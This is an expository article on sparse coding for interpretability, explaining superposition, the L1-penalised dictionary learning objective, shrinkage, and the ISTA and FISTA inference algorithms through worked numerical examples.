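# Sparse coding for decomposing neural network activations into interpretable features

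## Why a layer's activations are modelled as sparse sums of directions

Sparse coding, also called sparse dictionary learning, describes each item in a dataset as a sum of a few building blocks from a large set learned from the data. The method was developed in neuroscience and signal processing. Researchers now use it to break down a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, hoping that the building blocks will match things a person can recognise, such as a language, a landmark or an error in code.

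A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers called the activation vector x, where d, the activation dimension, is typically in the thousands. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation vector per token. Geometrically, x is an arrow from the origin in a space with d axes.

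### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In many layers, each number in an activation vector is the output of one neuron. Some neurons respond to a single property of the input, but others respond to several unrelated ones, so a researcher can't fully interpret the vector by giving each of its d axes one label. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle, and another neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the cats and cars shared some subtle shape, they looked at images optimised to excite that neuron. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with nothing in common.

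Such a neuron is polysemantic. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Following a computation from layer to layer is harder still. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

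### Features as directions

The features a network represents may not line up with its neurons, which are coordinates fixed by the architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls features hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A neuron that represents a single feature is the special case in which the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

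The linearity assumption applies only to the step from features to activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) stresses that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A network may need many layers to detect that a sentence is sarcastic, but it can then record the result by adding one vector.

Researchers disagree about how far this holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), separates a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, in which they describe only some. The evidence favours the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But researchers have also found features that occupy several interacting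 dimensions, as well as algorithms that rely on nonlinear representations. A sum of directions therefore only approximates an activation and may miss some of what the network represents.

### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but language plausibly involves far more than d properties. Superposition is the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions, in directions that are not all perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such features because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. However, features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others appear weakly active too.

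Elhage and colleagues showed in very small networks that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so interference causes little error and storing more features is worthwhile.

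Superposition would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since m directions cannot all lie along d axes when m is larger than d. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. The features never occur together, and each has a different correct next token.

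- If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.7.

The polysemantic neuron wins, with no superposition anywhere. In large language models superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues note.

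Work from 2026 also suggests that neurons are better units of analysis than previously thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely using neurons in its MLP layers (the blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately) as using learned features, and that roughly 100 neurons are enough to control its behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds on a proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across related patterns, which would mean that a neuron's meanings are more closely related than they appear.

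Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report more mixed results in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned sparse approximations of an MLP layer. Neurons were about as interpretable as the learned features when judged on their strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable across the whole range of activation. The learned features also did better on very specific patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching neuron and the best-matching learned feature, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The learned feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none, although neurons reached 20.1% in one mixture-of-experts model, a design with many more neurons.

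These findings apply to MLP neurons, but much interpretability work studies the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. No operation there singles out the individual axes. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would change the coordinates but leave the model's behavior identical. There is therefore no justification for interpreting a residual stream vector one coordinate at a time, and the meaningful directions have to be found another way.

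### Three directions in a plane

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, offer a picture small enough to check by hand. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and must store three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Give them three arrows of length one, 120° apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A colour is a triple of amounts between 0 and 1, and the layer stores the corresponding sum of arrows.

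The colour can't be recovered from the point alone, because different colours can land on the same point. The dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and the pale salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), since the salmon has 2/3 more of each arrow and equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. Adding any number t to all three amounts leaves the point unchanged, so if the amounts can be any numbers, every point in the plane has infinitely many decompositions.

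Suppose instead that amounts are never negative and that at most two colours are present at once. Any decomposition of a point can be made to meet both conditions by subtracting the smallest of its three amounts from all of them, which leaves one amount at zero and the other two at zero or above. No other decomposition of that point meets both conditions, so the ambiguity is gone. However, the layer can no longer store salmon or white, which need all three colours. Sparsity is an assumption about the data, and it resolves the ambiguity correctly only where that assumption holds.

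Even with sparse data, measuring each feature separately does not work well. When red and green are both fully on, the layer holds the point (1/2, √3/2). Projecting this point onto the red and green arrows gives 1/2 for each, but the true strength of each is 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the claim that a dot product with some fixed vector recovers each feature's strength. The first claim does not guarantee the second, and in general the strengths have to be solved for jointly.

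### Dictionary, atoms and coefficients

The general version replaces the three arrows with a matrix. The dictionary D has d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom: one learned direction, normally scaled to length one. The coefficient vector α, also called the code, holds m numbers that give the amount of each atom, and the model of an activation is

x ≈ Dα = α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + αₘDₘ,

where Dᵢ is column i. (Many implementations also add a constant vector, which one can subtract from x beforehand.) The dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds d. An atom is an estimate of a feature's direction, and whether it is a good one is a separate question. The number of true features, F, is something nobody knows for a real network, so m is a choice.

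An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the layer has neurons, so the same activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of atoms in many ways. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons. For any activation vector x that such a dictionary D can reproduce, the coefficient vectors α that satisfy x = Dα form a space of at least 4,096 − 512 = 3,584 dimensions.

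Sparsity reduces the number of codes that can reproduce x. Suppose two different codes, α and α′, each have at most k non-zero entries and both reproduce x. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to zero. So if D never maps a non-zero vector with at most 2k non-zero entries to zero, at most one such code can reproduce x. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes a slightly stronger condition, that the length of Dv is at least some fixed positive fraction of the length of v for every such v. This also keeps small errors in x from becoming large errors in α. The three colours meet the uniqueness condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, since D maps (1, 1, 1) to zero, which is why the example also needed the rule against negative amounts.

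Sparse coding uses three measures of a vector's size. The L0 norm counts the entries that are not zero, so a sparser code has a lower L0; for one input this count is the sparsity level k. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and it is what ‖·‖ means without a subscript. Three codes for the point (1/3, 0) show how they differ, with negative amounts allowed:

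| Code (red, green, blue) | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (2/9, −1/9, −1/9) | 3 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| (1, 2/3, 2/3) | 3 | 2.33 | 1.37 |

The code with the smallest L2 norm uses a little of all three colours, while the code with the smallest L0 or L1 norm uses only dark red. The sparse coding objective penalises L1 instead of L0 because minimising L0 exactly is computationally intractable in general.

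### When the dictionary is unknown too

So far D was given. In a real network the researcher has only activations, and must find the atoms and the coefficients together. Stack n activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the problem is to write

X ≈ DA,

where X is d by n, D is d by m and A is m by n. Column j of A is the code of sample j. Row i records how strongly atom i is active in every sample, and that row is what people read when they try to work out what an atom stands for. In the case of Bricken and colleagues, d was 512, m was 4,096 and n was 8 billion.

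Peng and colleagues use an analogy with an ordinary dictionary to explain why sparse coding should find the network's own features rather than another set of directions that might fit equally well. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree" and save a word each day. But to report a tree standing alone, they would then need "sidewalktree" plus a word meaning "no sidewalk", which cancels the saving. Separate words for the parts give shorter descriptions once the parts appear in enough combinations. The theorem assumes that activations are exact sums of at most k features and that the inputs include sufficiently varied examples of every combination of k features. Any smaller dictionary that still reproduces every activation must then use at least twice as many atoms for some input. Real activations meet neither assumption exactly, so the theorem gives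 a reason to try the method but does not prove that it succeeds.

In practice the codes are very sparse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) learned dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active on a token. The sums matched the activations only roughly, accounting for at least 65% of their variance.

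### Where the method came from

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They modelled small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and minimised the squared error plus a penalty that favoured having few active weights. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and got similar results.

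The data were 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten pictures of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all of the 192 learned patterns were localised, oriented edges much like the ones the cells respond to most strongly. Principal components analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had produced patterns spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images assembled from known parts, and it recovered the parts, including ones that were not perpendicular to one another. The main experiment had fewer patterns (192) than pixels (256), so by a simple count it was not overcomplete. Their next paper, Olshausen and Field (1997), *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, dealt particularly with the overcomplete case.

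Interpretability work treats the activity of neurons as the data and uses the coefficients to represent hidden causes behind it, whereas in the vision model the pixels were the data and the coefficients represented the activity of neurons. This fits the account of superposition that Elhage and colleagues propose, in which a network noisily approximates a much larger and sparser one. On that account, α would be the activity of the larger network's neurons. Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues learned their dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary together with an encoder that predicts the coefficients in one pass.

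## The objective: reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty

The factorisation X ≈ DA leaves open how close the match has to be and how sparse the codes. Sparse coding settles both by giving every choice of dictionary and codes a single cost and looking for the choice with the lowest. For one activation vector x, the cost is

½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁.

The reconstruction error, ½‖x − Dα‖², is half the squared length of the residual, the part of x that the weighted sum of atoms does not reproduce. The L1 penalty, λ‖α‖₁, is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values multiplied by λ, a positive number that the researcher chooses.

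With n samples, write x⁽ʲ⁾ for sample j and α⁽ʲ⁾ for its code. The full problem is to find the dictionary D and the codes α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ⁿ⁾ that minimise

Σⱼ ( ½‖x⁽ʲ⁾ − Dα⁽ʲ⁾‖² + λ‖α⁽ʲ⁾‖₁ ), with ‖Dᵢ‖ ≤ 1 for every atom i.

*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) used this form for photographs and genomic data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective and the same limit on atom length to language model activations. When D is known and only the codes are unknown, statisticians call the problem the Lasso and signal-processing researchers call it basis pursuit denoising.

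The objective needs both terms. If λ were zero, every dictionary whose atoms span the d-dimensional space would reach zero error, including the neuron axes, so the objective would not distinguish between them. The penalty alone is lowest when every coefficient is zero, whatever x is. The combined objective is low for dictionaries that reproduce the activations closely with small coefficients.

### Why atoms need a length limit

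If atoms could have any length, multiplying every atom by 1,000 and dividing every coefficient by 1,000 would leave the product Dα and the reconstruction error unchanged, but would cut the penalty to a thousandth of its value. Repeating this would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, leaving only the reconstruction error to minimize.

The limit closes this loophole. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) points out that it also forces every atom in use to have length exactly one, because lengthening a shorter atom and shrinking its coefficients to match would lower the objective. Olshausen and Field's original formulation had no explicit limit. According to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), their algorithm instead rescaled the atoms as it ran. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*,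 set every atom to length one to close the same loophole.

Because each atom has norm at most one, one unit of coefficient moves the reconstruction a distance of at most one. A code that reproduces x exactly must therefore have an L1 norm of at least ‖x‖, and it reaches that minimum only if every atom it uses contributes in the direction of x. This means exact codes have the smallest L1 penalty when some atom points in the same direction as the activation. Since there are far fewer atoms than activations, the dictionaries with the lowest total penalty have atoms along directions that many activations share.

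### One atom: soft thresholding

With a single atom D₁ of length one and a single coefficient a, the best coefficient has a formula. Let β be the dot product of D₁ with x. Expanding the square gives

½‖x − aD₁‖² = ½(a − β)² + ½(‖x‖² − β²).

The last part does not depend on a, so what remains is to minimise ½(a − β)² + λ|a|.

- For positive a, the slope is a − β + λ. It is zero at a = β − λ, which is positive only if β is greater than λ.
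- For negative a, the slope is a − β − λ. It is zero at a = β + λ, which is negative only if β is less than −λ.
- If β lies between −λ and λ, the cost rises in both directions from zero, and the best coefficient is exactly zero.

This rule, called soft thresholding, moves β towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.2, a dot product of 1 gives a coefficient of 0.8, and a dot product of 0.15 gives 0. If the dictionary has several mutually orthogonal atoms, the rule applies to each separately.

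Replacing the L1 penalty λ|a| with a squared L2 penalty, ½λa², gives the solution a = β/(1 + λ), which is smaller than β but zero only if β is zero. The slope of ½λa² is λa, which shrinks with a, so reducing an already small coefficient to zero barely lowers the penalty. By contrast, the slope of λ|a| stays at λ however small a gets. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* compares the L2 penalty to a spring, which pulls less as it nears its resting point, and the L1 penalty to gravity, which pulls with the same force until the object reaches the ground.

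The same thing happens in two dimensions if we cap the penalty and look for the code nearest to a given point, such as (1.5, 0.3). The codes with an L1 norm of at most 1 form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the nearest one is the corner (1, 0). If we cap the L2 norm at 1 instead, the codes form a disc and the nearest one is about (0.98, 0.20), where both coefficients are nonzero.

### Counting against adding up

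Penalising the number of active atoms, the L0 norm, would be a more direct way to keep that number small. If the atoms are at right angles, the best code with k active atoms keeps the k largest dot products unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If the atoms overlap, the best choice of one atom depends on which others are in use. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 3.6 × 10²⁹ subsets of size ten.

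Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works for every dictionary. Such an algorithm would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. NP-hardness only describes the worst case, though, and the sparsest code can be easy to find for particular dictionaries.

The L1 norm is the standard substitute for the L0 count of nonzero coefficients because it is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With D fixed, the reconstruction error is also convex in α, so any code that no small change can improve is a best code overall. *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) describes L1 as giving the closest convex problem to L0. For a single coefficient a between −1 and 1, |a| is the largest convex function that never exceeds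 the count, which is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else. Any such function is at most 0 at a = 0 and at most 1 at a = ±1, so by convexity it can't rise above the straight lines joining those points, which form the graph of |a|.

The code with the smallest L1 norm can still use more atoms than necessary. Consider a layer with three dimensions, the activation x = (3/7, 4/7, 1/7), and five atoms: the three axes, (6, −2, 3)/7 and (−3, 6, −2)/7. Adding the two slanted atoms with a coefficient of 1 each gives x exactly. No other code reproduces x with so few atoms, but this one has an L1 norm of 2. Using the three axes takes coefficients of 3/7, 4/7 and 1/7, for an L1 norm of about 1.14. The slanted atoms have the larger norm because they point in largely opposite directions, so most of what one adds the other cancels, while the L1 norm counts both coefficients in full.

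Penalties that rise steeply near zero and then flatten out, such as the logarithmic one that Olshausen and Field also tried, approximate the number of nonzero coefficients more closely than the L1 penalty does. They are not convex, so in general a solver can only find approximate solutions.

### Three atoms in a plane

An example shows how the terms balance when atoms overlap. A two-dimensional layer has a dictionary with a horizontal atom (1, 0), a vertical atom (0, 1) and a diagonal atom (1, 1)/√2. The activation is x = (1, 1), and λ is 0.2.

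| Atoms used | Coefficients | Residual | Error | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | (1, 1) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| horizontal | 0.8 | (0.2, 1) | 0.520 | 0.160 | 0.680 |
| horizontal and vertical | 0.8 and 0.8 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.040 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| diagonal | 1.214 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0.020 | 0.243 | 0.263 |

Each row uses the best coefficients for its atoms. The diagonal atom's dot product with x is √2, about 1.414, and soft thresholding subtracts 0.2 from it.

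The residual r is enough to check every mixture of the three atoms, including those not in the table. Raising the coefficient of atom Dᵢ slightly reduces the reconstruction error at a rate of Dᵢ·r, the dot product of the atom with the residual. If the coefficient is already positive, raising it also increases the penalty at a rate of λ. At the best code these two rates must be equal, or a small change in the coefficient would lower the objective. An unused atom may have any dot product with the residual between −λ and λ, because using it would then increase the penalty at least as much as it reduced the error.

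For the diagonal code, the residual's dot product with the diagonal atom is 0.2, which equals λ. Its dot product with the horizontal and vertical atoms is 0.141, which is below λ. Both conditions hold, and because the objective is convex, no mixture does better. For the code that uses the horizontal and vertical atoms, the residual's dot product with the diagonal atom is 0.283, which is above λ, so adding some of the diagonal atom would lower the objective.

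The code with the lowest loss is not necessarily the one that produced the activation. If the network had made x by adding a horizontal feature and a vertical feature, each at strength 1, the diagonal code would still have the lowest loss, but it would identify the wrong features.

### What λ controls

For x = (1, 1), changing λ alters only how strongly the diagonal atom is active. At λ = 1 its coefficient is down to 0.414 and the error is up to 0.5, and from λ = √2 onwards the code is empty. The activation x = (1, 0.5) shows how λ also changes the number of active atoms:

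| λ | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal | Active atoms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.441 | 0 | 0.649 | 2 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0 | 0.414 | 2 | 0.146 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.161 | 1 | 0.467 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |

In general, the code is all zeros once λ reaches the largest absolute dot product between x and any atom. Below that value, no formula links λ to the number of active atoms, as Mairal and colleagues note. Raising λ usually reduces that number, but occasionally increases it when atoms overlap. Researchers therefore have to try several values of λ and count the active atoms for each.

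An alternative is to minimize reconstruction error subject to ‖α‖₁ ≤ T. For a single activation, the two forms are equivalent because every λ has a matching T. They differ when the same λ or T is used for a whole dataset. A shared T sets the same limit for every token, whereas a shared λ lets a token with many active features have a larger code if the extra coefficients reduce the error enough.

When the dictionary is also learned, λ affects which atoms it contains. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows this on a toy network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions, each present in 5% of inputs. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 atoms and an L1 penalty, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring sign. Raising λ from 0.003 to 0.1 cut the average number of active atoms from 14.7 to 4.4 and more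 than quadrupled the reconstruction loss, but it also raised the share of features recovered from 15% to 77%. An average input contains only about one of the 22 features, so the autoencoders with the lowest error used far more atoms than there were features to represent. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that λ is well chosen. It is harder to say how far this applies to large networks, where nobody knows how many features are present.

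λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation vector is ten times longer, λ has to be ten times larger to give the same pattern of zeros, so a value that suits one layer may be useless in another.

### Shrinkage

Soft thresholding sets weak coefficients to zero and shrinks strong ones by λ. This bias, known as shrinkage, means that the code understates how strongly each feature is present. In the example with x = (1, 1), a coefficient of 1.414 on the diagonal atom would reproduce the activation perfectly and give an objective of 0.283. A coefficient of 1.214 gives a lower objective, 0.263, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the added reconstruction error.

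The L1 penalty reduces each active coefficient by exactly λ if only one atom is active or the active atoms are orthogonal. For two active atoms with positive coefficients and cosine similarity ρ, each coefficient falls by λ/(1 + ρ). In the table for x = (1, 0.5), the horizontal and diagonal atoms have a similarity of 0.707, so their coefficients each fall by 0.586λ. If the atoms were 120° apart, each coefficient would fall by 2λ. Adding λ back to every active coefficient therefore doesn't generally undo the shrinkage.

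*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argues that the L1 penalty is necessary for choosing which atoms are active, but adds unwanted bias to the estimates of how active they are. The penalty makes these estimates too low, which need not make the code any sparser, since an atom counts as active whether its coefficient is 1.214 or 1.414.

A simple repair is to use the penalty to choose the atoms, then keep those atoms and refit their coefficients to minimise reconstruction error alone. Refitting also measures the bias. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied it to autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty and found that it raised the activations on average. Refitting did not raise them in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and need no penalty. Bal measured the effect in the toy network, with about four active atoms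 per input. Refitting raised the magnitudes in the L1 autoencoder by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap, but changed the magnitudes in the autoencoder without a penalty by only 0.05%. Most of the L1 autoencoder's extra error therefore came from coefficients that were too small, rather than from the wrong choice of atoms.

### The probabilistic reading

The same objective follows from a probabilistic model of how activations arise. Suppose each activation is a sum of atoms weighted by coefficients α, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. Suppose also that each coefficient is drawn independently from a Laplace distribution with density (θ/2)e^(−θ|αᵢ|), which has a sharp peak at zero and a mean absolute value of 1/θ.

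By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given x is proportional to the probability of x given the code, times the prior probability of the code. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

‖x − Dα‖²/(2σ²) + θ‖α‖₁ + a constant.

Multiplying by σ² and dropping the constant leaves ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, with λ = θσ². The penalty weight λ is larger when activations are noisier or coefficients are typically smaller. The code that minimizes this objective is the most probable code under this model. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for sparsity penalties in general. In the 1990s, *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding* (Lewicki and Sejnowski) used a Laplace prior to learn overcomplete dictionaries.

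The Laplace distribution describes features poorly, though, because a coefficient drawn from it is never exactly zero, and fewer than 10% of draws are smaller than a tenth of the average size. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) notes that it expresses sparsity only weakly. The zeros in the solution come from picking the single most probable code, in which many coefficients sit exactly at the distribution's sharp peak at zero.

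Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, warn that using the L1 cost does not imply a belief in a Laplace prior, even though Gaussian noise and a Laplace prior lead to that cost. They cite a case where the coefficients are Laplace-distributed and the measurements are few and nearly noiseless, yet an L1 penalty estimates the coefficients less accurately than a squared L2 penalty does. L1 works well on vectors with a few large entries and many negligible ones, and long vectors of Laplace draws are almost never like that. The better argument for L1 is practical, since its solutions contain zeros and a computer can find them.

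A more faithful prior would give each coefficient a nonzero probability of being exactly zero. The most probable code would then be all zeros whatever the data, because any probability concentrated at zero outweighs a density spread over other values. The Langevin paper avoids this problem by sampling many plausible codes instead of searching for the most probable one.

The penalty is a plain sum over atoms and samples, which also amounts to treating all coefficients as independent, both within a token and between tokens. Mencattini and colleagues show that shuffling the patches of an image, along with their codes, leaves the objective unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't account for the fact that neighbouring patches often show the same object, or for any relation between neighbouring words.

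### Non-negative coefficients

Much interpretability work also requires the coefficients to be nonnegative. A feature such as "this text is in Korean" can be absent or present to some degree, but a negative amount of it has no clear meaning. With this constraint, the L1 norm is the sum of the coefficients, and the matching prior is the exponential distribution, the positive half of the Laplace.

When coefficients can't be negative, soft thresholding loses its negative branch and becomes max(β − λ, 0). This is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, applied to the dot product minus λ. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) observed that a ReLU unit with a bias acts as a shrinkage function for positive values only. The check on the residual also changes slightly, because an unused atom's dot product can now be any amount below zero.

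Unless coefficients are required to be non-negative, an atom's sign is arbitrary. Flipping an atom and all its coefficients leaves the objective unchanged, so every solution with m atoms has 2ᵐ equivalent versions. The requirement matters most for the arrangement Elhage and colleagues found in small networks, where two features point in opposite directions. With signed coefficients, one atom can represent both features, positive for one and negative for the other, which gives it two unrelated meanings. Non-negative coefficients force the dictionary to use a separate atom for each direction. The drawback is that a single property that runs from negative to positive also takes two atoms.

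### The missing ½

Papers write the reconstruction error in different ways, which changes what a given λ means. Multiplying the whole cost by a constant does not move its minimum, so the versions are easy to convert:

| Reconstruction error | Weight on the L1 norm | Equivalent λ with the ½ | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½‖x − Dα‖² | λ | λ | Mairal and colleagues; Barin-Pacela and colleagues |
| ‖x − Dα‖² | λ′ | λ′/2 | O'Neill and colleagues; Bal |
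| ‖x − Dα‖²/d | c | cd/2 | some sparse autoencoder code |

Bal's λ of 0.1, for instance, is equivalent to 0.05 when the reconstruction error is multiplied by ½. Averaging the error over the d coordinates can be particularly misleading, because the L1 weight then looks tiny. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) quotes a result by Wright and Sharkey that, with an L1 weight of c, a feature with true activation g shrinks to g − cd/2, which is soft thresholding in those units. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a weight of 0.001 therefore reduces every isolated coefficient by about 2.

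## Finding the coefficients when the dictionary is fixed

With the dictionary D held fixed, the objective is a sum of n terms, one for each sample's code. A solver can therefore handle each activation vector separately, in any order or in parallel. This task is sparse inference. Each problem is convex, so a different starting point changes only the time taken. (If several codes tie for the lowest cost, as they can when a dictionary contains the same atom twice, the starting point may also decide which of them comes out.)

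When atoms overlap, the best coefficient for one depends on the coefficients of the others, so soft thresholding the dot products once no longer gives the best code. The algorithms below all improve a code step by step. Some minimise the L1 objective exactly, while others limit the number of active atoms directly and find only an approximate solution.

### ISTA: step, threshold, repeat

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) alternates between the two terms of the objective:

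1. Start with a code α, usually all zeros.
2. Compute the residual, r = x − Dα.
3. Take a gradient step, replacing α with α + ηDᵀr. This raises each coefficient in proportion to its atom's dot product with the residual, which lowers the reconstruction error.
4. Soft-threshold every coefficient by ηλ, using the ReLU version if coefficients must be non-negative.
5. Go back to step 2 until the coefficients stop changing.

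Further iterations do not change a code that passes the residual check from the previous section. If an atom has a positive coefficient and its dot product with the residual is λ, the gradient step adds ηλ to the coefficient and the thresholding step subtracts ηλ.

The step size η is 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. This eigenvalue is the largest squared length that Dv can have when v is a code of length one, so it measures how much overlapping atoms can reinforce each other. In the three-atom example, the code (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) has length one and produces the point (1, 1), whose squared length is 2. No code of length one does better, so L = 2 and η = ½. With perpendicular atoms, L would be 1 and a single step would give the exact answer. For a large dictionary L can be expensive to compute, and Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm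 for Linear Inverse Problems*, also analyse a version that starts from a guess and increases it whenever a step fails a simple test. (They omit the ½ from the objective, so their L is twice as large.)

For x = (1, 1) and λ = 0.2, the dot products with the horizontal, vertical and diagonal atoms are 1, 1 and 1.414. Halving them and subtracting ηλ = 0.1 from each gives the first code, (0.4, 0.4, 0.607). This code leaves a residual of (0.171, 0.171), and a second step gives (0.385, 0.385, 0.628).

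| Step | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.607 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.628 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.793 | 0.295 |
| 28 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.166 | 0.264 |
| 29 | 0 | 0 | 1.187 | 0.263 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 1.214 | 0.263 |

The first step makes most of the progress, and later steps are slow. From step 2 to step 28, each step subtracts 0.0146 from each of the horizontal and vertical coefficients and adds 0.0207 to the diagonal one. These changes cancel in the sum Dα, so the reconstruction stays the same and only the penalty falls, by 0.0017 a step. Every overcomplete dictionary has directions in which the coefficients can change without affecting the reconstruction. Once the unwanted horizontal and vertical coefficients reach zero, each step halves the diagonal coefficient's remaining distance to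 1.214.

### FISTA: adding momentum

FISTA, the fast version that Beck and Teboulle introduced, takes the same step from a different point. If α is the latest code and α′ the one before it, FISTA applies the gradient step and threshold to

y = α + μ(α − α′),

which continues a little further in the direction of the last change. The momentum weight μ is zero at first and approaches 1. To compute it, start with q = 1, and at each step let q′ = (1 + √(1 + 4q²))/2, set μ = (q − 1)/q′ and replace q with q′. The extra arithmetic is negligible beside the products with D.

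Let α₀ be the starting code and α* a best code. Beck and Teboulle proved that after t steps the cost exceeds its minimum by at most

- L‖α₀ − α*‖²/(2t) for ISTA
- 2L‖α₀ − α*‖²/(t + 1)² for FISTA.

Making the guaranteed gap a hundred times smaller therefore takes ISTA a hundred times as many steps, but FISTA only about ten times as many. In the three-atom example, the bounds guarantee a cost within 0.01 of the minimum after 148 steps of ISTA or 24 of FISTA. In practice, ISTA gets that close in 23 steps and FISTA in 11. FISTA builds up momentum over the many steps in which weight shifts to the diagonal atom, and it sets the other two coefficients to zero at step 13, compared with step 29 for ISTA. It then overshoots, taking the diagonal coefficient to 1.264 before it settles at 1.214. This briefly raises the cost, which never happens with ISTA at this step size.

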